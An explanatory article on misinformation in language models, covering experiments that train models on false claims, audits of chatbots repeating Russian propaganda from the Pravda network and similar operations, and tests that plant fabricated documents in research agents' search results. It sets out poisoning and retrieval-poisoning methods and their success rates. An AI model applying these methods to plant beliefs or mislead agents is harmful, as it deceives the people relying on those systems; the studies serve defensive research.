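A model that repeats a false claim when asked about it might still not use the claim for anything else. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether false claims carry over into decisions. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a matched copy of each model on the same number of true statements. There was no trigger, and the training text never mentioned the task that came afterwards.

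The models were trained on a very heavy dose of false statements, with 1,000 for each targeted country in the main comparison. In the runs with the smaller Qwen models (made by the Chinese company Alibaba), false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, compared with 0.001% in the vaccine experiment. The results therefore show what can happen after concentrated exposure, but are little evidence of how often ordinary web data would have the same effect.

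On direct questions, the models trained on false information gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

The decision task was a guessing game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four of the cities. A simple program then picked the card that best fitted the answers, and could find the right card even if one answer was wrong. Because the program never changed, any change in its choices had to come from the model's answers.

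False capitals affected these choices much less often. The program picked the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained copies. Qwen3.5-9B favoured the false capital on 99.6% of direct tests, but its answers led to the false card in only 2.7% of games, compared with 0.3% for its truthful copy.

Even so, accuracy in the game fell for all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. Google's Gemma-2-9B dropped from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the false capital only about 10 points more often, so many of its extra mistakes were other cities. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be Madrid. Someone who checked the decisions only for Berlin would miss those errors.

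A model could answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. When trained on half as many false statements, each of the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet false training switched the 0.5-billion-parameter model from the correct choice to the false capital in 63 games, and 26 of those games involved these 15 cases. Two copies trained on true statements differed in this way in only about three games.

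Another of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, which asked for the currency or continent of a country's capital, is particularly relevant to research agents because they write out intermediate steps. When poisoned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to name the capital first, they gave the false city's currency or continent in 63 of 231 answers. When they gave only the final answer, this happened once. Apparently the models still stored France's currency, but writing down the wrong capital led them to give a different one. Only four questions passed the researchers' strictest checks, all from a single trained copy, so this result needs a larger test.

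General benchmarks again showed very little difference. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.31 points lower after training on false capitals than after training on true ones, on a test of 14,042 questions across many subjects. A difference that small could be due to chance.

### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they alleged were deliberately lit.

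The researchers trained copies of a small model on text in which 100 passages from these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. (The model is named as Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but as Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix.) They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They trained three models per condition and asked each one 12 questions about the fires, for a total of 36 answers per condition. Fifteen answers from the models trained on the false posts included claims of arson arrests, compared with three from those trained on corrected posts and one from those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were replies to questions that didn't mention arson or deliberate lighting.

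Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a fact-checker searching for "183" would have missed most of them. To find out whether the number or the wording had taught the models the story, the researchers varied each separately. When the training passages gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson", 7 of 12 answers repeated the arrest claim. When the passages said 183 but described the charges correctly, no answers repeated the arrest claim, although 5 of 12 repeated the inflated number.

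The team then applied a simple rule to each model's figure for how many people police had charged, deciding whether it was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Late in training, the models exposed to the false posts had almost stopped giving 183, but 86 of 96 decisions were still wrong, usually because the models now gave 133 or some other large number. By comparison, 68 of 96 were wrong after neutral training and 48 of 96 after training on corrected posts. These small models were poor at recalling the figure even without the false posts, which made them worse.

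### Trying to undo a false claim

The simplest remedy, to stop showing the model the false claim and keep training it on other text, failed in Tian and Rizoiu's tests. After more than 2,000 further training steps on text that didn't mention the affected countries, a Qwen model began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on true statements that contradicted the false ones worked much better on direct questions. When the original training had mixed true and false statements, which is closer to what happens on the web, correction brought the model back to preferring the true capital 98.8% of the time. Its accuracy in the guessing game fell slightly after the correction, to 82.7%.

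When false statements had completely replaced the true ones, correction again fixed the direct answers, with the true capital ahead at least 96% of the time. Yet accuracy in the game fell to 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Truthfully trained copies that went through the same correction scored 88.4%. The corrected model answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was the right answer. This happened in all three runs, but they all used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In tests with larger models from other families, correction also worsened the decisions of copies that had never been trained on false statements, so the poisoning may not have caused the errors in those models.

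Putting the right information in the prompt worked better. When the prompt included the distinction between charges and other legal action, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers by the models trained on false posts. A research agent that retrieves the right document may therefore avoid repeating a falsehood its model has learned. The falsehood remains in the model, however, and the agent may repeat it when a search finds nothing.

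Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 by training it on 40,000 generated documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They intended the method to let developers control what a model treats as true. They call a claim a "belief" if it affects the model's behaviour as real knowledge would. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely the model applied this claim, they gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven.

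Plausible falsehoods mostly persisted when the model was told that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason at greater length before answering made almost no difference. Claims that contradicted basic science persisted less reliably. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

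Slocum and colleagues found that the claims they implanted carried over widely into practical tasks, whereas false capitals affected only a minority of choices in Tian and Rizoiu's game. The training material may explain much of the difference. Slocum and colleagues used varied documents that described a world where the claim was true, including its consequences, while Tian and Rizoiu repeated short sentences about capitals.

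### The largest commercial models

These studies trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch and altered existing models of up to 70 billion. At those sizes, false text can change a model's answers, standard benchmarks can miss the change, and at least some of it can carry over into other tasks. It is unknown whether the same amounts of false text would have the same effect on the largest commercial models.

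The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less vulnerable. Instruction tuning removed more of the planted preference from the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested. But Souly and colleagues' backdoor was no harder to plant in a larger model, and Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims held at least as firmly in larger models. None of these experiments reproduced the full filtering and later training that a commercial model goes through.

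A developer could learn a lot by searching its own training data for a known false claim and counting the documents that support and contradict it. Outsiders can't do this because the companies don't publish the data. For instance, they can't count how many pages from the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories, went into a given model. They can question the finished model, but even if it answers a direct question correctly, the false claim may still affect its decisions, as in the guessing game.

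## Propaganda and missing coverage in web search

When a chatbot repeats a false claim from the web, it often links to the page, so outsiders can study web search much more easily than training data. Since early 2025, several organisations have asked chatbots about false claims from Russian propaganda. Their figures for how often the answers repeated the claims range from 5% to about 70%.

### How a page gets into an answer

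A chatbot with web access doesn't search for every question. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in which the model decided whether to search (appendix, *Additional methodological details*). When a model does search, a search engine ranks the pages that match its queries, and the model reads some of them before it answers.

Good coverage may not reach the model even when it exists. IPPR, a British think tank, found in *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* that the BBC was entirely missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news questions, partly because it has tried to block AI companies from using its content.

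The links under an answer may also omit some of what the model read. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested two models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, searched in two ways but gave citations for only one, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

Search engines normally rank a marginal website below many better-known pages, so it is unlikely to supply an answer. It has a much better chance in a *data void*, a topic with few or no reliable sources, because it can rank first with little or no competition.

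Invented events usually start out as data voids, since newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry claimed to have captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Global Disinformation Index, this had not happened, so the mainstream press had nothing to cover and the story appeared only on Russian state-aligned sites. The researchers asked Mistral Large, a French language model, about the village eight times. Some answers stated the capture as fact, and others attributed it to the ministry, with or without a warning. One kind of answer didn't repeat the claim and instead noted that the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank that tracks the front line, had not listed Volnoye among Russia's recent captures.

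That answer treated the institute's silence as evidence, which Bayes' rule supports. Suppose the ministry would announce the capture 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Suppose the institute would not mention the capture 20% of the time if it were true and 95% of the time if it were false. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 0.4, and someone who started at even odds should be only 29% confident that the village fell. A model that reads only pages about Volnoye would find the announcement but wouldn't notice that the institute hadn't mentioned the capture.

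### The Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes pro-Russian stories on websites in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, was the first to detect it. Early site records link the network to TigerWeb, an IT company that Yevgeny Shevchenko founded in Crimea in 2010. The first sites appeared in 2013 and targeted places in Russia and Ukraine. In June 2023 the operators added "pravda" sites aimed at Western countries that supported Ukraine, and by April 2024 Viginum had counted at least 224 sites.

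The sites mostly republish content from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media accounts. They appear to use machine translation, so adding a language takes very little effort. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, puts the output at more than three million articles a year. Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that the network had grown from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000.

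In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project suggested that these articles were meant for machines. It called the practice *LLM grooming*, the mass publication of false narratives to influence the answers of language models. Its researchers had found the sites so hard to use that they did not seem intended for human readers. The sites averaged only about 31,000 visits a month in November 2023, which fits this view. The network also publishes in Maori and Scottish Gaelic, where it could probably expect few human readers.

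This evidence is circumstantial. The network's first sites are about nine years older than ChatGPT, so its operators did not build them for chatbots, although they may have expanded the network with chatbots in mind. An operator whose funders reward volume would also produce huge numbers of articles that nobody reads. Mass publication can also help links spread to Wikipedia and social media, where some of the network's material has appeared. Low traffic could mean that the propaganda failed to attract readers.

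Leaked documents about another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, which the investigative journalism network OCCRP reported on in 2026, give more direct evidence of intent. According to *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026), they describe a plan to create tens of thousands of cloned websites and publish on a large scale. The planners calculated that the material would also reach language models and shape their answers. The goal, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*, was to "create an alternative information ecosystem", which would affect what AI systems later "know" about the origins of the war and Ukraine's conduct in it.

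The documents show that at least one Russian operation planned to influence language models, but they concern a different organisation from the one behind the Pravda network and don't show that the plan worked. Contractors also have reasons to oversell their plans. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, reports that Israel, too, has spent some of its foreign influence budget on pro-Israel material that it hopes chatbots will pick up. A legal industry called generative engine optimisation also tries to get clients' content into AI answers. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies in this industry.

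### Grooming or missing coverage?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, published the audit that made the Pravda network famous. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (Meduza, 2025) quotes NewsGuard describing a deliberate strategy to infiltrate the data that chatbots retrieve.

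According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, about a third of the 450 answers (roughly 150) repeated a false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda site. Even if all 56 repeated a false claim, more than 90 others did so without linking to the network. The chatbots may have found those claims elsewhere, learned them in training or accepted the question's premise.

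Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They wrote 13 English prompts, taking five from NewsGuard's report. Three more covered broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and the remaining five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They put each prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. That gives

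13 prompts × 4 chatbots × 4 instances × 2 locations = 416 answers

Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini's rate was 13.5% in both cities, or 14 of the 21. When the researchers repeated a prompt, 3–4% of answers changed in ChatGPT, Copilot or Grok, compared with 17% in Gemini. A single run of each prompt could therefore have given a misleading result for Gemini.

The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, almost all of them from Copilot. Four of these answers used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About two thirds warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation campaigns. The remaining third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", so a reader might reasonably conclude that the facts were in dispute.

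NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the links and the prompts matching obscure Pravda stories produced the other 20, so the prompts about the three broad claims produced none. Even some of NewsGuard's prompts produced no links, including one about whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, according to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, another appendix to the study. Alyukov and colleagues had reasoned that successful grooming would produce links across all kinds of prompts, so they concluded that data voids were the better explanation.

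They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question, according to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a security blog post.

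NewsGuard's choice of prompts can't fully explain the gap, though. Alyukov and colleagues collected 160 answers to five of NewsGuard's prompts. Even if all 21 false answers had been among these, the rate would be only 13%. The different chatbots, NewsGuard's other prompts and its scoring must explain the rest.

The evidence for data voids is suggestive, but three broad prompts is a very small sample, and most of the links came from a single product. The researchers also couldn't rule out other explanations, such as hallucination, although they thought hallucination was unlikely because several chatbots made the same false claims and none invented a web address.

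Grooming and data voids can both explain why chatbots cite propaganda. If a claim about an Armenian laboratory exists only on Pravda sites, the missing coverage explains why a chatbot cites them, but somebody still had to publish the claim there. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Their results are good evidence against the alarming version of the grooming theory, in which sheer volume drowns out well-covered facts, but not against a more modest version, in which an operator publishes on thousands of obscure subjects and becomes the only source on some of them.

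The study also can't say much about Pravda stories that a model learned in training, since those come without a link.

Later audits have found very few links to the Pravda network. ISD's *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found only two across 300 answers. In November 2026, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published a study of 31,739 answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. It traced 4,531 citations to sources that hostile states own or influence, but only 44 of them, about 1%, led to the Pravda network, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The systems were much more likely to cite older or more openly Russian sources, such as Russia's foreign ministry, the state news agency Sputnik, the online encyclopedia Ruwiki and long-established Russian-language websites.

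### The 2026 audits

NewsGuard ran its latest test with the US broadcaster NPR in July 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the team wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The six chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. NPR counted both muddled and completely wrong answers as failures. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

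NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary web search, which most audits don't do. It measured how often the relevant results on the first page only repeated the falsehood. The chatbots did better than those results, and the AI summaries that appear above them did worse. A user who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda, at least on stories like these. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, which is a fair criticism of most of these audits.

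The British think tank Demos also published an audit in July, *GEO for Geopolitics*, which tested five models on narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded this supposed human rights group, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The audit covered 50 of the foundation's narratives in three languages, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). One narrative claimed that Zelensky was installing cryptocurrency mines at nuclear power stations, according to Glavcom's *Чат-боти почали поширювати російські фейки про Зеленського*.

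Miller, who led the research, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers achieved the operation's goal. Another 30.9% engaged with its claims without identifying the source as sanctioned or illegitimate, and roughly half rejected the falsehoods. The answers contained 437 different links to sites that repeated one another. A model that counted these sites as independent would be far too confident, as with the ten websites that copied a trade newsletter.

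Demos also cited the websites' design as evidence that the operation targeted AI systems, since 98% of the pages it audited allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. This evidence is weak. The blogger behind flyingpenguin points out that a common website plugin sets this permission automatically, and that Euronews' article about the Demos report has the same setting. Gizmodo's article about Israel has it too. The blogger also objects that Demos did not test whether the claims came from the models' web searches or their training data.

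The Armenian news outlet CivilNet tested how chatbots responded to seven false narratives that had circulated before the country's June 2026 election. Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude about each narrative in Armenian, Russian and English. They used a neutral question, a leading question and an instruction to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst. They ran each prompt twice, for a total of 504 answers.

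One narrative drew far more wrong answers than the others. It began with fake videos of rock stars criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. When CivilNet asked neutrally whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him, 11 of 24 answers were yes. Neutral questions about the other six narratives got one wrong answer in 144. The rock-star result is what one would expect from a data void, but it is also the hardest to score. Some answers named real musicians, including Serj Tankian of System of a Down. CivilNet treated these as false because its reporters could find no such criticism, which is weaker evidence than showing that a video is fake.

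The Global Disinformation Index looked for data voids on purpose. It built its questions from stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. Of 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% and Mistral Large in 71%. An answer counted as repeating a claim even if it named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is

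- Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%
- Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

These rates are still high, but far below 70%. If the researchers asked every question eight times, as they did with the one about Volnoye, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, so a few unusual questions could change the result a lot.

| Audit | Questions | Language | Answers | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
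| Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard), March 2025 | About false claims from the Pravda network | English | 450 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | About broad and obscure Kremlin claims | English | 416 | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas (ISD), October 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious, about the war in Ukraine | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | 300 | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
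| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | English | 180 | Failed to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| Miller (Demos), July 2026 | About one sanctioned group's narratives | Three languages | 3,000 | Fulfilled the operation's objective | 16.6% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues (CivilNet), 2026 | Neutral, about artists criticising Pashinyan | Armenian, Russian, English | 24 | Repeated the false narrative | 11 answers (46%) |
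| Hovhannisyan and colleagues (CivilNet), 2026 | Neutral, about all seven narratives | Armenian, Russian, English | 168 | Repeated a false narrative | 7.2% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | About claims in data voids | English in the published examples | 128 per model | Repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Comparing the audits with one another doesn't explain why their results vary, because they differ in too many ways at once. Some of the audits are more useful for this because they changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

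The wording of the question had a large effect. In CivilNet's test, 7.2% of answers to neutral questions contained direct propaganda, compared with 53.3% when the user told the chatbot to play a role. Writing a propaganda article on request is a different failure from misinforming someone who wants to know the truth, so a rate that combines them is hard to interpret. Leading questions produced direct propaganda in 4.2% of answers, slightly less often than neutral ones, perhaps because a blatantly false premise prompts a more cautious answer. ISD found the reverse for citations, with neutral questions leading to Russian state-attributed sources 11% of the time, biased ones 18% and malicious ones 24%. However, a model may well look up Russian sources to answer a question about Russia's position and still reject what they say.

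Language can matter even more. Defence24 reports that in the NATO study, 34.6% of answers to Russian-language questions about Latvia cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. For Sweden, the figure was 20.9% in Russian and no more than 0.6% in any of the other four languages. ISD saw little difference between languages, but it didn't test Russian. An audit in English could therefore miss much of Russian speakers' exposure to these sources. The NATO study counted citations and did not show that the answers were false. But readers often had no warning about the source. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

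A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited in the NPR article, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. It also means auditors can get almost any error rate by choosing how obscure their questions are. The Global Disinformation Index's 70% rate applies to people who ask about things that only Kremlin-aligned sites have covered, and nobody has published good figures on how many people do that.

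Some auditors also have a stake in the results. NewsGuard's business is rating news sources, so it may benefit if AI companies believe they need such ratings. The Global Disinformation Index, which describes itself as a not-for-profit company, recommends in its report that chatbots use lists of sites to exclude. In its own small test, a list removed nearly all the listed sites but didn't clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims. These interests are a reason to ask for the full questions and scoring rules. They don't make the results wrong, and NewsGuard's most recent test was fairly favourable to the chatbots.

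### Half a million answers a month

The American Sunlight Project has tried to estimate how many propaganda-influenced answers people in the EU actually receive. Its figure is at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. For each country, the calculation is roughly:

answers = population × share using chatbots for news × share of news interest in Ukraine × prompts per visit × 0.18

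The share of people using chatbots for news comes from the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey. The calculation multiplies this share by the population and assumes that each person who uses a chatbot for news does so once a month. The Reuters Institute's headline figures are for weekly use, so the true number of visits is probably at least four times as high. The American Sunlight Project acknowledges that this makes its estimate too low. Counting the whole population, including small children, raises the estimate slightly.

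The share of interest in Ukraine comes from Google Trends, which only scores topics relative to one another. In the American Sunlight Project's illustration, a topic with a score of 50 next to one with 100 makes up a third of all searches, which is true only if nobody searches for anything else. Adding more topics would lower Ukraine's share. The method also assumes that people ask chatbots about the same subjects they look up on Google. If they don't, the estimate could be too high or too low, and nobody can tell by how much from the published result.

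The number of prompts per visit is an average for visits about any subject, from a study by the user research firm Nielsen Norman Group. People may ask more follow-up questions about a war than about a recipe, so using this average could again make the estimate too low.

The final factor, 18%, is the share of answers in ISD's study that cited a Russian state-attributed source. It is the weakest factor because it is the only one that concerns Russian influence, and it measures citation rather than influence. An answer that quoted Russia's foreign ministry and then contradicted it would count. ISD also wrote equal numbers of neutral, biased and malicious questions, but it is unlikely that two thirds of ordinary questions about Ukraine are slanted towards Russia.

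Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. At the 11% rate ISD found for neutral questions, about 308,000 of these would cite a Russian state-attributed source. ISD found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers. If these were in separate answers, the same calculation gives fewer than 19,000 answers a month that cite the network.

AI companies could replace most of these guesses with counts from their own records. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. This data could show how many users ask about Ukraine, which languages they use, and how often the answers draw on state media. Researchers would still need to read a sample of the answers to find out how many repeated a falsehood as fact.

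## How research agents come to adopt false conclusions

A research agent may read dozens of pages before it writes anything, so it has a better chance of spotting a false page than a chatbot that answers after a single search. But in experiments from 2026, agents often failed to compare pages and reject one that didn't fit the others. In one study, a single false document changed the conclusions of more than half the reports.

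### Where an agent can catch a false document

Suppose someone writes a fake research paper claiming that LED street lighting cuts night-time accidents by 30%, and the paper is online when the city official's agent starts work. The agent has several chances to reject the paper.

The plan determines what the agent can later compare the paper with. If one step is to find police accident records, the agent may later have figures that contradict the paper's 30%. During the search, the agent may see only a title, a web address and a line or two of text, which is rarely enough to judge a paper by. The agent probably has its best chance of catching the problem when it reads the whole document, because it can then notice that the paper doesn't name the cities it studied, or look up the institute that supposedly published it.

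The agent then takes notes, which can leave out the paper's weaknesses. It might record that LED lighting cuts accidents by 30%, along with the name of an institute, but not that the paper left out the cities. When the agent synthesises its findings, this note looks much like its notes on genuine studies. By the time it writes the report, it may have already reached its conclusion and only be deciding how to phrase it.

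Agents handle these steps differently. DeerFlow, an open-source agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, keeps the documents it retrieves and passes them to the component that writes the report. WebThinker, also open-source, splits the question into smaller ones, condenses what it finds into a memory and drafts the report section by section. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this extra handling may drop some false evidence. A third agent, OmniThink, cuts pages into chunks and writes each section from the three chunks most similar to its topic. Because it selects for relevance, it can pick chunks from an invented paper on that topic.

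### What one false document did

Zhu and colleagues took 100 research questions from DeepResearch Bench, a public test set, and used the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro to invent a false conclusion for each. One question was about how to model a catalyst in an electric field. Its false conclusion was that a recent version of a chemistry program had a feature that solved the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. The feature doesn't exist, but as in a data void, there may be no page that contradicts the claim. The researchers checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records to make sure they were false.

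The model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion. Each had a supposed publisher of high, medium or low authority, with five institutions at each level, and took the form of a paper, news article, blog or social media post. This gave 60 documents per question (3 × 5 × 4) and 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the researchers' checks.

The team added these documents to the search results of DeerFlow and WebThinker, running each agent on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of the six combinations, they measured the *false-conclusion adoption rate*, the share of an agent's reports that endorsed the planted false conclusion. Reports that only mentioned or refuted the conclusion did not count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro both wrote the documents and judged the reports, which is not ideal, but its judgments matched those of human judges on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

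Without a false document, the adoption rate was 0% in all six combinations, compared with an average of 54.7% with one. The 0% is not very surprising, since an agent would be unlikely to arrive at such specific falsehoods by chance, but it shows that the falsehoods in the reports came from the planted documents.

More documents made little difference. The average was 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Ten websites copying one newsletter could mislead an agent that counts them as ten reports, but with these agents the other nine would have added little. The documents' position in the search results didn't matter much either. The rate was 66.2% with them at the top of the list and 64.5% at the bottom.

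The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its web results, so they uploaded the documents as a user's own files and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. This test is closer to the official attaching a consultant's study that was false than to the agent finding a false page on the web. The agent might also give more weight to a user's own files than to a stranger's website.

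### Authority, style and timing

Agents were more likely to adopt a false conclusion when it came from an impressive source. In the six open-source combinations, the average adoption rate was 61.0% for high-authority institutions, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low. Style made a larger difference, with a rate of 61.0% for documents written like papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Gemini was much less likely to adopt conclusions from low-authority sources, doing so only 8% of the time, compared with 54% for high-authority ones.

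An agent can reasonably trust a research institute more than an anonymous post, provided the institute really published the document. By Bayes' rule, a famous name or an abstract is good evidence only if false documents are less likely to have one than genuine documents are. But anyone can type a name at the top of a page, and a language model can write an abstract in seconds. An agent could look for the paper on the institute's own website, which would be much better evidence than the document's style.

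Timing had the largest effect on whether agents adopted false conclusions. Zhu and colleagues introduced false documents at different stages of an agent's search. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents were in the first set of search results, 44.2% when they were available in later searches, and 85.5% when they were added to the last set before the agent wrote its report.

The middle figure is hard to compare with the others because, in that condition, a document appeared only if it was relevant to one of the agent's later searches. In the first and last conditions it always appeared, so the rise from 40.5% to 85.5% is the better comparison. An agent that sees a falsehood early may find better evidence later, or may have so much else to write about that it leaves the falsehood out. WebThinker benefited most from seeing the documents early, adopting 27.7% of the false conclusions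 compared with DeerFlow's 53.3%. When the documents appeared just before the end, WebThinker adopted 87.7%, slightly more than DeerFlow. Its lower rate in the early condition was apparently due to the research it did afterwards, since it was no better at rejecting a false document when it had to decide immediately.

### Recognising a falsehood and still adopting it

In these tests, Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading. They had any other document rewritten until all five models classified it that way. The three models that ran the research agents were among the five, so each could identify the documents as false when asked. Yet the agents endorsed the documents' false conclusions in 50% to 76% of their reports.

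A model checking a document has one thing to judge and can spend all its searches on it, while an agent studying catalysts gets ten results from every search and has no particular reason to doubt any of them. The perfect score on the fact-check also comes from how the researchers selected the documents, so it doesn't mean that these models can spot every falsehood.

A less selective test suggests that models miss many unreliable websites. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents by adding one unreliable website to real search results. When GPT-4.1-mini was asked to screen the results for unreliable sites, it caught 44.2% of them. The same model did worse as a search agent, with the unreliable site misleading it in up to 90.5% of runs. The researchers call this difference a knowledge-action gap.

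*DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents by researchers in Hong Kong and Hefei, gives a better idea of what goes wrong in between. Its 100 questions have answers that no true document states directly. One asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To answer, an agent has to combine a list of suppliers with certificate dates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records each lead to the right answer. In the second version of the test, the researchers left these records in place and added one short article that named the wrong supplier.

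OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 81.7% of the questions correctly without the false articles and 15.7% with them. It still retrieved at least one true record in each of the 100 runs with a false article that the researchers examined. But it searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45.

The agent probably needed only a few more searches to find the records that would have shown the trade magazine article to be wrong. Still, stopping early is often sensible, and a person in a hurry might also stop at an article that answers the exact question if nothing so far contradicts it.

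The researchers describe the danger with a simple model. Suppose an agent has read the false article and needs *m* more searches to disprove it. Before each search, there is a probability *s* that it stops and accepts the article. It reaches the truth only if it continues every time, so

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent has a 20% chance (*s*) of stopping at each search and needs four searches, its chance of stopping too early is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The same agent could answer every question correctly when there is no false article to stop at. Allowing it more searches wouldn't help, because it isn't using the ones it has. The researchers did not measure *s* for any real agent, so the formula illustrates the problem rather than predicting how often it occurs.

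In another test, GPT-5.4 received all the original records at once, so it didn't have to search. It answered all 100 questions correctly without the false article and 91 with it. In the ordinary test, the false article had changed 68 of its correct answers to the article's false answer. Since GPT-5.4 missed only 9 questions when it had both the article and all the records, it was able to use the records to reject the article on at least 59 of those 68.

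Stopping early can't explain every failure. In two of three closely examined runs, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that disproved it.

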